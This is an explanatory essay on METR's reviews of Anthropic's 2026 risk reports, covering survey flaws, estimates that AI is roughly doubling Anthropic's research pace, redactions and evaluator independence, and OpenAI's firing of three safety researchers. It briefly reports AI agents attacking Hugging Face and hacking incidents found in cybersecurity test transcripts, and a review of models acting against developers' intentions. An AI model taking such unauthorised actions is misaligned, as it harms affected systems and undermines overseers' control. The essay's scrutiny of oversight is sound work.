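In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The model did so well on most of the company's tests that the tests could no longer show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

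METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, argues that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It lists several faults in the survey. The worst was that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%, so even 16 identical answers could not show that the risk was very low.

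The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The sample was small, at sixteen people. METR also doubted that employees could judge AI's effect on their work, since the developers in its first trial had misjudged it badly.

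Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them, and four then chose "unlikely". The company said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

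METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But following up only with worried people would bias the result even if every conversation was fair. Suppose four employees misread the question, so that two overstated their worry and two understated it. Anthropic would correct the first two answers and keep the other two.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. The public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research, and METR's own tests supported the same conclusion. Anthropic was therefore probably right, but its survey could have produced the same result even if every employee had put the chance at 40%.

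### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also objected in May that AI could speed up research dramatically long before it replaced every researcher. By August, Anthropic had a new threshold that covered this. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes it in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). According to the post, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models are improving twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

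In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

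The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it left out the company's doubt. That doubt mattered because the threshold was also a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic had meant as an early warning.

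That same week, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's investigation or seen the redacted evidence, thought the company had already crossed it.

Anthropic's incentives are a poor explanation for its wording, because it had reasons both to emphasize acceleration and to play it down. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like rapid progress. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration would support that call. But crossing a safety threshold invites scrutiny.

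### Eleven weeks of access

METR's fullest evidence came from a longer investigation between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, staffing, AI use, and the computing power used for training. They did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

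The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers errors in each model's score but not METR's choices about how to analyse the scores. When METR changed its assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

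METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It offered two explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Including unreleased models made a large difference to the result. To put released and unreleased models on one timeline, METR dated each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and then returned to its old pace. The newer internal models make that explanation much less likely. An outsider without access to them could reasonably have underestimated the acceleration.

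However, Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. The slow period also makes it harder to say whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the threshold's baseline is the company's fastest sustained pace, while the baseline for METR's index includes the slow months.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how well this estimate applies to more complex work.

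### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

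If research is now twice as fast as before and AI is credited with 80% of the acceleration, then on the simplest reading AI contributed 0.8 of the 1.0 increase. Progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes research about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast. Anthropic could therefore have crossed a threshold for total progress while its public statement about AI's own contribution was still correct.

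Several other figures from Anthropic sound like estimates of the same thing but are not.

| What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day in spring 2026, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Employees' own speed with the best internal model, by their own estimates in October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Improvement in Anthropic's models since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
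| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the figure for code and warns that it is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used that figure to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. His estimate assumes each line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagreed with him. The figure of 12 came from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

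A formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt may help reconcile these figures. It makes progress proportional to L⁰·⁵⁵ × C⁰·⁴⁵, where L is research labour, whether by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. Computing power matters because an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for it to run. If AI made everyone 12 times as productive and computing power stayed the same, progress would be 12⁰·⁵⁵, or about 3.9, times as fast. That is still twice METR's estimate. Employees may have exaggerated, or they may have been thinking of the tasks where AI helps most.

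Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the same formula to dispute METR's 80%. METR had ruled out growth in the computing power used to train models as a cause, but experiments need computing power too. Suppose AI doubles L and the company doubles C to keep up. The rate of progress doubles, but doubling L alone would have multiplied it by only 2⁰·⁵⁵, or about 1.5, so AI directly caused less than half of the increase.

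This is partly a disagreement about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more computing power only because AI gave its researchers more experiments to run, AI was also indirectly responsible for that part of the increase. But the distinction matters to a government that wants to slow progress, because it could restrict computing power for experiments even if it could not stop researchers from using AI.

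Outside experts seem to have underestimated the speedup. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In the spring, Anthropic had reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called this very unlikely for their work as a whole. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold increase in labour would roughly double progress, which is about what METR found six months later. The models had improved in the meantime, so the doubts may have been right at the time.

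METR changed its view after seeing Anthropic's data, which suggests that METR had erred because it lacked feedback. If it had been unwilling to reconsider the lesson of its early-2025 trial, that people overrate AI's help, it would have found reasons to dismiss the data.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers of METR's assessment can't check most of this themselves. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, so readers cannot judge METR's finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration.

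METR reports that Anthropic justified the redactions by saying competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR did not endorse this reason, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

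The reason for the redactions is serious. If Anthropic has found ways to speed up AI research, publishing them would help every competitor, and people who want AI development to slow down should not want that either. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader who hasn't seen the redacted evidence can't tell how much of it a competitor could have used.

A few weeks before METR's report came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists could form their own views and more easily spot an evaluator that was incompetent or too friendly to the company. She also wanted AI companies to learn from one another's safety practices through these reports. This works well for methods of monitoring agents, but the reports would also spread methods of speeding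 up research.

A second evaluator could check the judgement without publishing the evidence. If Anthropic showed the same unredacted material to another team, and that team reached its own conclusion before seeing METR's, readers would at least know whether the two agreed. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful option, a congressional subpoena for the full report.

### Whether reviewers avoid the companies' mistakes

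METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, so it lacks the most obvious incentive to favor the companies it assesses. But those companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR also depends on their cooperation, because it can't investigate a company's internal data without the company's permission.

Its terms have varied a good deal, as three of its reviews of Anthropic show.

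| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated R&D, February report | The report, unpublished supporting material and answers to questions | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Research acceleration, October 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

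The second of these reviews concerned the risk that Anthropic's models would act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, but had little confidence in the methods Anthropic used to reach that conclusion. They described the review as relatively lightweight and had no internal data beyond the report.

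The lack of redactions in the first two reviews is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because METR had seen less of the company and had less confidential information to withhold. In the third review, METR learned much more but could show readers only a small part of the evidence behind its conclusions.

A veto is more worrying than redaction. In the 1920s, the Ethyl Corporation had the right to approve the US Bureau of Mines' drafts on leaded petrol, and the bureau's findings suited the company. METR had some protection because Anthropic let it disclose during the first review that the work was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing was published. The result was also critical of Anthropic, which suggests that the veto did little to soften it. But evaluators who know that a company can block publication may tone down a draft before the company sees it, which would not appear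 in a record of redactions.

Outside reviewers are getting better access to AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company said its evaluators should not hold shares in it or depend on it financially. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests during the acceleration study, and reviewers can request only records they know or suspect exist.

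Preparing for a review can uncover problems before the review begins. The July search that found Anthropic's three hacking incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, so Anthropic had held the evidence for seven months without noticing it. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

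Shared assumptions are harder to deal with than limited access. METR measured Anthropic's progress with Anthropic's own version of an index, and took much of its other evidence from Anthropic's employees. If good scores on well-specified tasks exaggerate a model's usefulness in research, METR and Anthropic will both overestimate that usefulness, and their agreement will be weak evidence that they are right. Cotra expects scientists outside the AI companies to bring a fresh perspective, partly because they have less to gain from faster progress. They would be more likely to question whether the scores reflect usefulness, but the redactions leave them with little to examine.

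Anthropic's own oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request an external review of the risk report. Mowshowitz noted in August that the Trust had not done so.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also need employees who will talk to them. In early October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company did not say what the information was or who received it.

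The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests.

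OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals followed an investigation that found violations of clear policies, and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust.

Both accounts could be partly true, since people can break a rule on confidential information while trying to make AI safer. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to enforce such rules. If employees decided for themselves what to give evaluators, companies would probably let fewer evaluators in. But outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was fair without knowing what the three shared and what the policy allowed.

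The dismissals could make employees less frank whichever account is right. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement over safety. An employee who doesn't know why Korbak was fired can't tell which answers to METR might get them fired too, so it's easiest to say as little as possible. The factory workers who reported fewer than 5% of their injuries and illnesses were also afraid of discipline. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing rules on what its staff may tell evaluators and letting the evaluators see any case where it punishes someone for talking to them.
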